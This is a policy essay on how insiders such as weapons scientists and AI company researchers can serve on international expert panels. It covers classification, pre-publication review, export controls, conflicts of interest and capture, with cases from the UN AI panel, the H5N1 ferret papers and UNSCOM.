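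Assessing those effects does depend on some things that governments keep secret, because the damage would vary with how many weapons each side launched, how powerful they were, what they hit and whether they exploded in the air or on the ground. A war planner would know more about this than a warhead designer. Elliott, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff in policy debates about using nuclear weapons, is the closest to a war planner on either panel. He could tell colleagues that a scenario looked unrealistic without describing any real plan. However, he retired in 2015, so his knowledge was about ten years old when the committee published its report.

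The main scientific dispute about nuclear winter is over how much fuel a city contains and how high the smoke would rise. Weapons laboratories have argued their side in public. In 2018 a Los Alamos group published simulations of a war between India and Pakistan in which too little soot reached the upper atmosphere to cool the climate much. Dubey was not a co-author. Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and others who had predicted severe cooling replied that the group had assumed a target area with too little fuel. The National Academies committee included Lundquist, from Livermore, and Nicole Lovenduski, from the University of Colorado, who had both published on the climate effects of a regional nuclear war. A committee without laboratory staff could have read the same papers, but someone who builds such models would probably spot a weak assumption sooner.

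Counting employers would work no better on a panel about engineered pathogens. A virologist from a military biodefence laboratory may have spent her whole career on vaccines and know little of what her colleagues know about how an attacker might produce or release an agent. A retired technician who worked on a weapons production line might know much more, but the membership list could describe him only as a consultant.

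### Company staff on AI panels

The United Nations' *FAQ* reports that its AI panel drew applicants from over 140 countries. It gives no breakdown by employer, so outsiders cannot tell whether few company researchers applied or the selectors passed them over. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The UN General Assembly required candidates to disclose conflicts of interest and allowed no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation, but it did not bar company staff.

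The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists five people who work for large companies: Girmaw Abebe Tadesse (Microsoft), Joëlle Barral (Google DeepMind), Maximilian Nickel (Meta), Silvio Savarese (Salesforce, which sells business software) and Andrei Neznamov (Sberbank, a Russian state-owned bank that also develops AI models). Three more have leading roles in smaller firms: Román Orús at Multiverse Computing, Awa Bousso Dramé at CoastGIS and Tuka Alhanai at Ghamut. Two academics have co-founded AI companies, and Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba's cloud business, now directs a Chinese research laboratory. People with company experience therefore hold between 5 and 11 of the 40 seats, depending on the definition.

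The panel also covers schools, farming, children's rights and the labour market, and model developers have no special knowledge of most of those subjects. That may justify having no more than 11 seats, even though companies build most of the leading AI models. The number of members who could describe the strongest unreleased models would be more useful to know.

Probably very few can. Nobody on the list works for OpenAI or Anthropic. Tadesse's laboratory applies AI to sustainability, humanitarian work and health, according to CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel*. Barral's biography mentions healthcare, imaging and robotics, and Neznamov's field is AI governance. Savarese works on AI agents, which is closer to the subject. Nickel is the best match because he leads research at Meta on the governance of the most advanced models and on alignment, the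 problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Job titles are weak evidence, though, since researchers in large companies hear about work that is not their own.

The panel's first report, published in July 2026, is better evidence, and it suggests that the company members have so far added little to the information available. The General Assembly asked for a synthesis of "existing research", and the panel had about three months to write it. Of the report's 386 references, roughly 30 are to material from AI developers, such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies, technical papers on DeepSeek's models and a Google blog post about its cloud business. The rest are mostly to journal articles, preprints and publications by governments, UN agencies and research groups. None are to internal test results that a company had supplied to the panel.

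The United Nations panel writes that developers "retain proprietary visibility" of their systems and that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. Although its members include research directors from Google DeepMind and Meta, the panel was still describing the companies' knowledge from the outside. The members may have had too little time to do otherwise, and the panel plans wider consultations and shorter reports on particular subjects. But an employee who serves in a personal capacity does not speak for her company and has no authority to release its data.

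Defence insiders would have had even less chance to use their knowledge. The panel interprets its non-military mandate as excluding malicious uses of chemical and biological technology that concern the military domain. It also says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about the danger that AI will help groups outside government make biological weapons. Many people with practical experience of making such weapons gained it in state programmes.

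Company executives had more prominent roles on the UN's previous AI body, which Guterres convened in 2023 to advise on international governance. James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, co-chaired it, and its members included Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Natasha Crampton, who led Microsoft's work on responsible AI. Murati was well placed to know about unreleased models. But the group's task was to recommend institutions, and its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, proposed the scientific panel that now exists. The group's members had little occasion to discuss confidential test results. An executive as senior as Murati may also find it harder than a junior researcher to contradict her company in public, whatever the terms of her appointment.

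The International AI Safety Report gives companies a smaller part, in which their staff review a draft that other people write. A reviewer from a developer can correct a mistake about how companies train models or warn that a claim is out of date. But she sees the text after the writers have chosen their questions, and her employer decides whether she may mention anything confidential. If she leaves a passage alone, the writers cannot tell whether it is right or whether she was not free to correct it. Bengio and colleagues also list as a contributor Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests companies' models for deceptive behaviour, sometimes before release. Apollo's access to models may help the report more than including a company employee who is not allowed to talk.

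The European Commission bans serving employees of AI providers from the EU's scientific panel, so the panel should have none. Yet it may end up with better information than the UN panel. Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the panel can ask the Commission to demand information from a company that provides a general-purpose model, if the panel needs it for its work. The Commission may refuse, and the panel is so new that this arrangement has hardly been tested. Still, it gives the panel a legal route to some of what a company knows without seating the company's employees, so counting insiders on a panel doesn't measure its access to inside information.

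### When governments oppose the panel

Several of the governments that employ the most insiders opposed the two UN panels. France, Russia and Britain voted against the nuclear panel in a General Assembly committee in November 2024, while China voted in favour and the United States, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea abstained, according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*. France and Britain reportedly tried and failed to persuade other NATO members to vote no. The full General Assembly approved the panel that December by 136 votes to 3, with 29 abstentions.

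In *The devastating consequences of a nuclear war are already clear*, Britain's disarmament ambassador, David Riley, argued that the world had long known the facts, noting that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 already recognised the devastation a nuclear war would cause. That is fair in general, but it does not settle how much soot a burning city would produce, which scientists still disagree about.

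The panel has two weapons-laboratory employees, one from China, which supported it, and one from the United States, which abstained. It has none from the three states that voted against it. Two people are too few to show that a government's vote affects whether its insiders take part, and the UN's announcement does not show who nominated whom, but there is good reason to expect such an effect. Andrew Haines, a British professor of public health, sits on the panel although his government voted against it, and he could have applied without asking any ministry. A physicist at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment would probably need her employer's permission to help with a study that her government had called unnecessary. Government opposition is therefore little obstacle to academics but probably a large one to insiders.

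Governments can also withhold information from a panel whose members they accept. The General Assembly only "encourages" states to give the nuclear panel data, so a nuclear-armed state can send nothing without breaking any obligation. China similarly withheld raw data on early COVID-19 patients when the WHO's investigators asked for it.

American opposition to the AI panel came after the selection was over, so it kept nobody off the list. The Assembly had created the panel by consensus in August 2025, but in February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on the members and lost it by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. The US representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

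The limit of two members per nationality probably mattered more, because the United States has so many of the leading AI companies. Both American seats went to academics, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, as Desmarais noted in *UN creates first global AI safety panel*. American companies still have employees of other nationalities on the panel, namely Tadesse (Ethiopian), Barral (French), Nickel (German) and Savarese (Italian). A company with large federal contracts might now hesitate to lend the panel staff or data, though no company has publicly given that as a reason.

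A government's support can also count against a candidate. Ukraine abstained in the February vote because of Neznamov, Russia's nominee. Its representative said he had close links with Russian institutions and helped to manage a leading state-owned bank, which raised the possibility of a conflict of interest. A weapons scientist nominated by a nuclear-armed state would probably face the same suspicion, however honest she was. A retired scientist could avoid part of this problem by applying without her government's nomination.

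## Secrecy duties that bind insiders

An insider who joins a panel has to work out what she may say there. Five different restraints can apply to her, though people tend to call them all "secrecy", and a panel that asks the wrong body for permission will not get it.

| Restraint | Who imposes it | What it forbids | How long it lasts | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | A state, by law or executive order | Showing the information to anyone without a clearance and a need to know | Often until a set date; for US nuclear weapons data, until the government declassifies them | The department responsible for the information |
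| Pre-publication review | A government agency, through an agreement its staff sign | Showing a relevant draft to uncleared people before the agency has checked it | For life | The agency, one text at a time |
| Export control | A state | Passing listed technical knowledge to foreigners, even at home | While the knowledge is on the list and unpublished | A licensing office |
| Trade secrets and non-disclosure agreements | A company, by contract and with the law behind it | Disclosing or using confidential business information | Until the information becomes public or the contract lapses | The company |
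| Information hazard | The author's own judgement, or an editor's or funder's | Nothing, in law | While the information would help someone do harm | Nobody in particular |

### Classification

The United States classifies most of its secrets under a presidential order. An official decides that disclosure would damage national security and marks the document, often with a date on which the secrecy ends. A separate law, the Atomic Energy Act, covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons and on the production of their key materials. The law calls this Restricted Data. No official has to mark it first, and its secrecy has no expiry date. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), new information that fits the definition, which lawyers call "born secret", counts as classified until the Energy Department's classification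 director has ruled on it.

The Energy Secretary or the deputy can classify nuclear information even if a private person or company produced it without government money. An AI company that tested whether its model could help design a warhead might therefore create classified information.

The rules presume that basic science, the general effects of nuclear weapons, and the date, place and approximate yield of American tests are unclassified. Detailed designs stay secret, even for retired warheads. Officials may not classify information to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment, or withhold information that concerns only public health or the environment. A weapons scientist could therefore say much more to a panel on the effects of nuclear war than to one on how hard it is to build a bomb.

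Anyone can propose that the department declassify something, and people with access can formally challenge a classification. Agencies sometimes release sanitised evidence instead, such as the degraded satellite images that American agencies gave to environmental scientists.

### Review for life

Former American intelligence staff also have a duty to submit their writing for review before publication, even if it turns out to contain no secrets. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had agreed to do this but published a book about the fall of Saigon without first showing it to the agency. The government did not argue in court that the book revealed classified information, but in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court upheld the agreement and gave the government Snepp's profits.

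Four decades later, five former officials and military officers also challenged the system and lost. In *Edgar v. Haines*, Niemeyer (2021) wrote for a unanimous appeals court that they had given up the right to object by signing agreements that bind them during employment "and at all times thereafter". The court accepted that reviewers must see a broad range of texts to find the few passages that need cutting. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022.

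Melvin Goodman, a plaintiff who left the CIA in 1990, said the agency took eleven months to review one of his books. Richard Immerman, another plaintiff, said he waited about six months for a decision on a history of the CIA. He appealed, and the agencies let him restore roughly 80% of what they had cut. The court did not test these accounts, but if Immerman's is right, most of the original cuts were mistaken.

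The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, set common rules for pre-publication review in 2024. They require former staff to submit relevant material before showing it to co-authors, peer reviewers or even their own lawyers. The rules also cover CVs and remarks for panel discussions. Agencies should try to answer within 30 business days, or 90 for a book. ODNI's *Clarification of Requirement Included in Intelligence Community Directive 711* explains that former staff need not submit a text if no reasonable, well-informed intelligence professional would think it contained secrets. Some readers had thought that former staff must submit everything they write. Just Security, an online law journal, praised the new standard but said that the directive had left out some critical changes.

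An agency's approval to publish means only that its reviewers found nothing they needed to block. The rules of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence state that approval does not authenticate the contents, so a panel can't cite an agency's approval as evidence that the author is right.

### Exports, company secrets and hazards

Export controls can apply to conversations. Under US Commerce Department rules, telling a foreign colleague in California about controlled technology counts as an export to that colleague's country. The State Department applies a similar rule to military technology. Both rules can cover unclassified information, but the government can license the exchange. Published information is mostly exempt, as are the results of basic research that scientists intend to publish. The Commerce Department also exempts manuscripts that authors send to foreign co-authors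 with the intention of publishing them. The State Department has no such exemption.

American law protects a trade secret for as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it confidential. Non-disclosure agreements often go further and cover ordinary business information. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company, with the loss of shares they had already earned as the penalty. OpenAI then said it would not enforce those terms. A company can release its staff from confidentiality with a single letter, which is much simpler than declassification, but it has no duty to consider a request to do so.

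Information hazards are the hardest to manage because no institution is in charge of them. A biologist may know how to make a pathogen more dangerous from unclassified work that no company owns. Since 1985, American policy has been that the government should classify basic research if security requires it and otherwise leave it unrestricted. For unclassified work, the scientist and whoever funds or publishes the research usually decide what to disclose.

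### Two authors and one chapter

Suppose an international panel wants a chapter on whether AI models could shorten the work of building a nuclear weapon. It invites a retired American warhead designer and a current researcher at an American AI company to write it with colleagues from Brazil and Japan.

The designer can accept the invitation without asking anyone, but the AI researcher probably first needs his employer's consent to do outside work, even in a personal capacity.

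On the first video call, the Brazilian colleague shares a web page about warhead design and asks the designer whether it is accurate. She can't answer, because under the Code of Federal Regulations a leak does not declassify nuclear data, and people with access must not confirm a leak's accuracy or even say whether it is classified. A physicist who had never held a clearance could give an opinion freely. The Japanese colleague then asks the AI researcher how well his company's unreleased model answers questions about weapons design. Trade-secret law and his contract bar him from replying without the company's permission. If the company's tests produced new information about weapons, he may also need the Energy Department's approval.

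The designer faces her biggest obstacle when she starts writing. The Energy Department must review anything meant for publication that might contain Restricted Data. If an intelligence agency sponsored her access to secret reports, she must also submit relevant passages to that agency before her co-authors see them. Reviewers can object to a combination of unclassified facts because together they may reveal something that none reveals alone. They may let her move the sensitive parts to a classified annex, but her co-authors could not read it. If she adds new material in response to her co-authors' edits, she may have to repeat the process.

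Export rules affect the two authors differently. The Commerce Department's exemption probably lets the AI researcher send his draft abroad, but not discuss controlled chip technology on a call if he doesn't plan to publish it. The designer's subject is closer to the military technology on the State Department's list, so her safest course is to send her colleagues only text that the government has already approved for public release.

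Even if both authors obtained every permission and every sentence was lawful, a chapter that carefully explains which bomb-making steps AI speeds up could help someone build a bomb. The authors would have to decide together what to leave out, perhaps with advice from someone who had no stake in the chapter.

The designer would face more rules than the AI researcher, but the process gives her target dates, written reasons and a right of appeal. The researcher depends on one company, which could give him permission in a day or refuse without explanation. A panel should therefore ask his employer for written permission before drafting starts, and let the designer begin with a section she can write from public sources.

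### The bird flu papers

Withholding information may be sensible, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the reason for it is good or just convenient. A dispute in 2011 and 2012 shows one way to let them judge. Ron Fouchier, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had separately made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it very rarely spread between people.

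The US National Institutes of Health had funded both teams. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to read the papers before publication. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions but leave out the methods and the specific mutations. The board couldn't compel the journals, and the work wasn't classified, so the only reason to withhold anything was the information hazard. The journals held the papers back voluntarily.

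The board feared that someone could copy the experiments, and nobody can withdraw the methods once they are published. Its critics replied that health workers needed to know the mutations to recognise a dangerous strain in poultry. Officials considered sending the details only to scientists who needed them, but found no workable way to do this. In February 2012 the participants at a World Health Organization meeting, mostly flu researchers, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

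The board met again in March to read revised versions. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. By then Fouchier had made clear that the ferrets infected through the air had not died, so the board's first decision may have rested partly on a misunderstanding. Michael Osterholm, a board member who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, complained in a leaked letter that the organisers had stacked the second meeting in favour of publication.

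The Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his paper to an American journal. He applied under protest and received one in April. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June 2012. A Dutch court backed the government in 2013, but an appeal court later set that ruling aside on procedural grounds.

Although the public did not see the disputed details during the argument, it could judge the decision fairly well because people outside both teams had read the full papers, published their reasons and disclosed how the vote split. They also changed their advice when the evidence changed. Osterholm complained about who spoke at the meeting, a problem that secrecy did not cause.

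### Weaknesses in the internet's encryption

In December 2026 outsiders had much less to go on. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other government offices announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

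The companies had a good reason to withhold the methods. Banks, governments and websites can't replace their encryption quickly, and a published attack would help criminals and hostile states before they finish. Even naming the algorithm would show rivals where to look. Defenders can start work without knowing the method or the algorithm, because the advice to move to the new standards is the same. The companies also said that the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public, and that finding them early gives defenders time to act.

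Anthropic had published similar work that posed less risk. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither finding affected systems in use. This suggests that the company withholds attacks on systems in use and publishes the rest, a rule outsiders can at least understand.

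They could not check whether the threat was as limited as the companies said. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, neither the companies nor the government explained whether the flaws weaken the mathematics behind the affected standards or break the standards completely. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports without naming sources that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. He also reports that the government had asked the companies to pause the work, partly for fear that China might steal it, and that it was unclear whether all of them had done so.

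The companies' statement argues against slowing legitimate research into attacks on encryption, which is work they do themselves, so they have an interest in how people read the episode. Their argument may still be right, but a reader would like to hear it from someone who had seen the evidence and had nothing to gain.

In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, written before the joint statement, Soghoian (2026) said he understood that the experts who knew the details were sworn to secrecy and risked losing access if they spoke. The public had only hints. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he trusted that P-256, a widely used method, was broken in the technical sense, and another expert reached a similar guess by studying which algorithms the NSA's advice singled out. Soghoian mainly worried that panic would lead to a rushed upgrade that took down important systems. If the guesses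 were right, the experts were withholding a name that serious attackers could work out, while ordinary administrators still did not know which systems to fix first.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre provided a partial check. Its chief technology officer told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and that there was no immediate threat (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). However, the centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and he would not identify the algorithms either, so readers had a second official opinion but no more evidence.

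The companies might have offered more evidence without publishing the attack. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, explains that a full attack is easy to verify because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. If the attack is secret, independent cryptographers could instead give the company test keys to break. This would work only if the attack were already practical. If it reduced the computation needed for codebreaking but still left far too much to carry out, the companies or the government would have to let a few specialists read the mathematics in confidence, much as the biosecurity board had read the flu papers.

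The companies could also have published a cryptographic hash of their findings, but the joint statement contains none. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it would let anyone confirm later that the companies had not altered the text. It would not show whether the claims were true, but people could hold the companies to them once the danger had passed. The companies have weaker reasons for hiding the dates than for hiding the methods. Dates might reveal how fast a company's models are improving, but they would also show how long the government and the companies had known before they warned anyone.

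### Reporting a danger

Company staff who believe that a serious risk is being kept confidential have some legal protection, mostly for reports to the authorities. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, people can disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. The exception gives little protection to a researcher who has seen something dangerous but legal.

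California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that took effect in January 2026, partly fills this gap. It bars developers from using contracts to stop covered staff from reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that arises from a catastrophic risk, and from punishing those who report one. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Staff can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, and the largest developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. But the law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found the same evidence would have to rely on more general laws.

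The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects people who report to the authorities and, in some circumstances, people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act or the public faces imminent danger. It does not cover classified information. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 to protect AI workers nationwide, including contractors. Legal protection may not resolve much when employer and employee disagree about what happened, as is the case with OpenAI and the three safety researchers it dismissed in October 2026.

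Writing a chapter for an international panel does not count as reporting to an authority under any of these laws. If the AI researcher put an alarming unreleased test result in his draft, he would probably breach his contract. If his job was to assess such risks and the result met SB 53's threshold, he could lawfully take it to California's attorney general, who would have no duty to tell the panel.

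## Forms of capture and the evidence for them

An insider who has permission to speak may still pull a panel towards her employer's view. Capture can happen in at least five ways, and a rule that prevents one may not prevent the others. A conflict-of-interest form, for example, would reveal that a panel member owned shares in an AI company, but not that the company had chosen which test results the panel saw.

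| Form | How it bends an assessment | Example | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | A member's income depends on the finding | A scientist with shares in an AI company judges whether its models are safe | Disclosure, exclusion from some decisions, pay from a neutral source |
| Instruction | An employer tells a member what to say | A ministry orders its weapons physicist to dispute an estimate of fallout | Independent contracts, a ban on taking instructions |
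| Shared outlook | Members make the same professional assumptions without noticing | AI engineers all assume that the next model will fix today's faults | Members from rival institutions, separate written answers |
| Dependence on the source | Whoever holds the evidence chooses what the panel sees | An AI company hands over only its favourable test results | Several sources, the panel's own measurements, legal powers |
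| Covert use | Someone exploits the panel's access for another purpose | A spy joins an inspection of a vaccine factory | The panel's own staff and equipment, limits on what they pass on |

### Money

Researchers have measured the effect of money more precisely than that of other forms of capture, because they can compare what industry-linked and other authors conclude about the same question. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Of the 31 reviews by authors with tobacco-industry ties, 29 concluded that passive smoking was harmless, compared with 10 of the 75 by other authors.

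After controlling for quality, peer review, topic and year, Barnes and Bero found that the odds of a "no harm" conclusion were 88.4 times as high for industry-linked authors as for others (95% confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5). The interval is wide because so few industry-linked reviews found harm, but even its lower end is a very large effect.

Barnes and Bero's study does not show whether money changed any scientist's views. Tobacco companies may have sought out scientists who already doubted the danger, and the study counted authors who had taken part in industry-sponsored activities as well as those who had received funding. This matters less for choosing a panel, because a panel full of scientists the industry favours would be lopsided whether or not money had changed their views.

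Industry money can also affect a panel whose members have no industry ties, through the literature they read. More than a third of reviews on passive smoking declared it harmless, compared with 13% of those without industry links. Readers could not always tell which reviews to discount. Law (1993), reviewing *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality*, criticised the book for not disclosing that its author was a consultant to the tobacco industry. Law also noted that expert committees in several countries had examined the evidence systematically and found a definite hazard, so the industry's efforts had not stopped panels from reaching the right answer.

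Tobacco was probably an extreme case. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The equivalent ratio for the passive-smoking reviews is about 7. But the sponsored drug studies did as well as the others on most standard checks of method, and better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who was getting which treatment. A panel that checked each study's methods could therefore miss the bias unless it also knew who had paid for the study.

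An AI researcher who owns shares in her company has an obvious stake in what a panel says about it, but it is unclear whether the effect on her judgement would be closer to that of tobacco industry funding or pharmaceutical industry funding. Disclosing the shares at least lets readers discount her view. The ozone treaty's technology panel, which had a long dispute over the pesticide methyl bromide, relies heavily on disclosure.

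### Shared outlook

Disclosure forms do not reveal assumptions that a whole profession shares. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who had worked at the Pentagon and later leaked its secret history of the Vietnam War, thought that access to secrets could itself narrow people's outlook. In December 1968 he warned Henry Kissinger, soon to be President Nixon's national security adviser, about the effects of receiving perhaps fifteen or twenty special clearances. He said Kissinger would first feel exhilarated, then feel foolish for having written about policy without the secret information, and after about two weeks start to think that everyone without it was a fool. Kissinger would need two or three years to learn how often the secret reports were wrong.

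Daniel Ellsberg told Henry Kissinger that whenever he listened to someone without his clearances, he would wonder whether they would give the same advice if they knew what he knew. Ellsberg said this was so tiring that people gave up listening and became "incapable of learning from most people in the world", however experienced those people were (Mother Jones, *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge*, 2010).

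The warning comes from Ellsberg's account of his speech, which he published more than thirty years later. A reviewer in The Nation (*Who Will Tell the People?*) cautioned that Ellsberg's understanding of his relations with other people was open to question. But Ellsberg said he had seen the change in himself as well as his colleagues, which would be an unflattering thing to invent. The warning also fits the experiments in which people gave information extra weight because it was secret, although those experiments did not follow officials over several years.

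To expose what each institution took for granted, Ellsberg also suggested that Kissinger send the same questions about the Vietnam War to several government agencies and ask them to answer separately. Kissinger did so early in 1969. Military commanders and the embassy in Saigon were consistently more optimistic than the CIA and the Pentagon's civilian analysts. The optimists' figures implied that it would take 8.3 years to bring the rest of the South Vietnamese population under government control, and the pessimists' figures implied 13.4 years, if it happened at all. All these officials had access to secret information, yet their views differed according to where they worked. A panel could use the same method by asking members from different institutions to write down their estimates before discussing them.

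Bank supervision provides stronger evidence that employers shape their staff's judgement. In the United States, federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many of the same banks on a fixed schedule, using the same rating scale. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. The paper linked the difference partly to the weight that state examiners gave to local economic conditions. It found no support for the claim that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks, so a ban on moving between regulators and banks would probably not have made the ratings consistent.

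Daily contact can also change an examiner's outlook. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed the danger. Staff he interviewed for his 2009 report described examiners deferring to the banks they supervised. One said that within three weeks of starting the job, they had seen capture set in. The interviews cannot show how common this was. Rotating examiners regularly is the obvious remedy, but those who move on every year or two may never understand a complicated bank well.

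### UNSCOM and the governments that staffed it

Instruction, dependence and covert use all appear in the history of the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM). The Security Council created it in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the International Atomic Energy Agency dealt with the nuclear programme. Iraq had to admit inspectors to any site without advance notice.

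The UN had few people who could recognise a disguised weapons factory, so UNSCOM asked governments for people who could. Its professional staff were on secondment, still paid by their home employers. The UN paid the secretaries and accountants and gave inspectors about $100 a day for local costs, UNSCOM's spokesman, Ewen Buchanan, said in a Yale-UN Oral History interview (2001). The British Foreign Office paid Buchanan's own salary. Governments also donated equipment and cash, and UNSCOM's first chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, spent much of his time asking for money.

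The arrangement quickly brought in rare expertise, often from national defence laboratories. Jonathan Tucker, a former inspector, wrote in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (1996) that evidence at factories with both civilian and military uses usually lay in details that only a trained observer would notice. At Al Hakam, a plant in the desert southwest of Baghdad, Iraq claimed to make a bacterial pesticide and animal feed. But the drying machine on the pesticide line could produce particles that were too small to settle on crops and the right size to reach deep into the lungs. Documents later confirmed that Iraq had built the plant for biological weapons, and UNSCOM blew it up in June 1996. Iraq also declared that only ten scientists had worked on its biological programme. UNSCOM noticed that the list had no middle managers and eventually found that more than 150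 scientists and senior technicians had taken part.

Inspectors had orders not to seek or accept instructions from any government. Tucker thought that national interests still influenced many of them, "if only unconsciously". Buchanan said that UNSCOM's chairmen tried to use governments' expertise and information without taking their advice. This was difficult because a government could decline to send more experts, and its inspectors would eventually go back to work for it.

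UNSCOM also needed governments' intelligence to know where to look. It could use secret satellite photographs to brief its chairman's office and chief inspectors, but its analysts could not keep them. To reduce this dependence, UNSCOM borrowed a U-2 spy plane from the United States, and from September 1991 it chose what the plane photographed and kept the film. By 1996, according to Tucker, its own analysts were picking most of the sites for surprise inspections.

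UNSCOM became more dependent again when it started to eavesdrop. The Iraqi security services that hid the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so listening to them could reveal much more than the location of missile parts. In 1996 and 1997 inspectors carried commercial radio equipment that picked up the services' coded messages. Analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States interpreted the recordings, according to *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999). Scott Ritter, a former inspector, told the Boston Globe, in an article reposted by Global Policy Forum, that the UN had run the operation until March 1998, when the United States pressed the British and Israelis to stop helping. He said the Americans then took over with the approval of UNSCOM's new chairman, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler.

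After the takeover, UNSCOM could no longer see all the intelligence its inspections made it possible to collect. The intercepts went by satellite to the NSA, which passed only some of them back, according to officials quoted in The Irish Times' *UN must `act firmly' on US spy charges*. The Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed interception equipment at UNSCOM's request. It gave Butler and his American deputy the intelligence relevant to disarmament and kept the rest, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. Only experts from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand reportedly had full access. The Americans explicitly excluded France and Russia, although both were permanent members of the Security Council, to which UNSCOM reported.

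A separate American operation was a clearer abuse, because UNSCOM apparently knew nothing about it. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that the American technicians who installed UNSCOM's remote camera system were intelligence operatives and had hidden antennas in it (summarised in CBS News, *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*). The antennas picked up messages between Iraqi commanders and their units, which had nothing to do with UNSCOM's task, as Springer notes in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. *MI6 officers worked in Iraq as UN inspectors* (Lashmar and Usborne, 1999) reported that British foreign intelligence officers had joined UNSCOM teams and gathered intelligence independently.

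These reports relied largely on unnamed officials. The White House would not comment on whether it had kept information from UNSCOM, and Ritter, who had resigned in protest at American policy, did not offer proof of all his claims. RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999) reports that Butler denied UNSCOM had facilitated spying. But the Americans' partial admission is solid evidence, and in 2002 Ekeus publicly accused the United States and other countries of manipulating the inspections for political ends (BBC News, *Iraq arms teams were 'manipulated'*, 2002).

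The inspections had already stopped before the revelations. Iraq banned them in August 1998, and the inspectors left just before American and British air strikes that December. Newspapers reported that information gained through UNSCOM had helped the United States choose targets for those strikes, which made it much harder to present the inspectors as neutral. *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* (Crossette, 1999) cites diplomats who said the affair might damage other UN disarmament work. Russia called for UNSCOM to be abolished. UNSCOM never returned to Iraq, which had no UN weapons inspections under the Security Council's disarmament mandate for almost four years.

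### The change to UN employees

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), under Hans Blix, a Swedish former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Earlier that year a review panel had recommended that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments.

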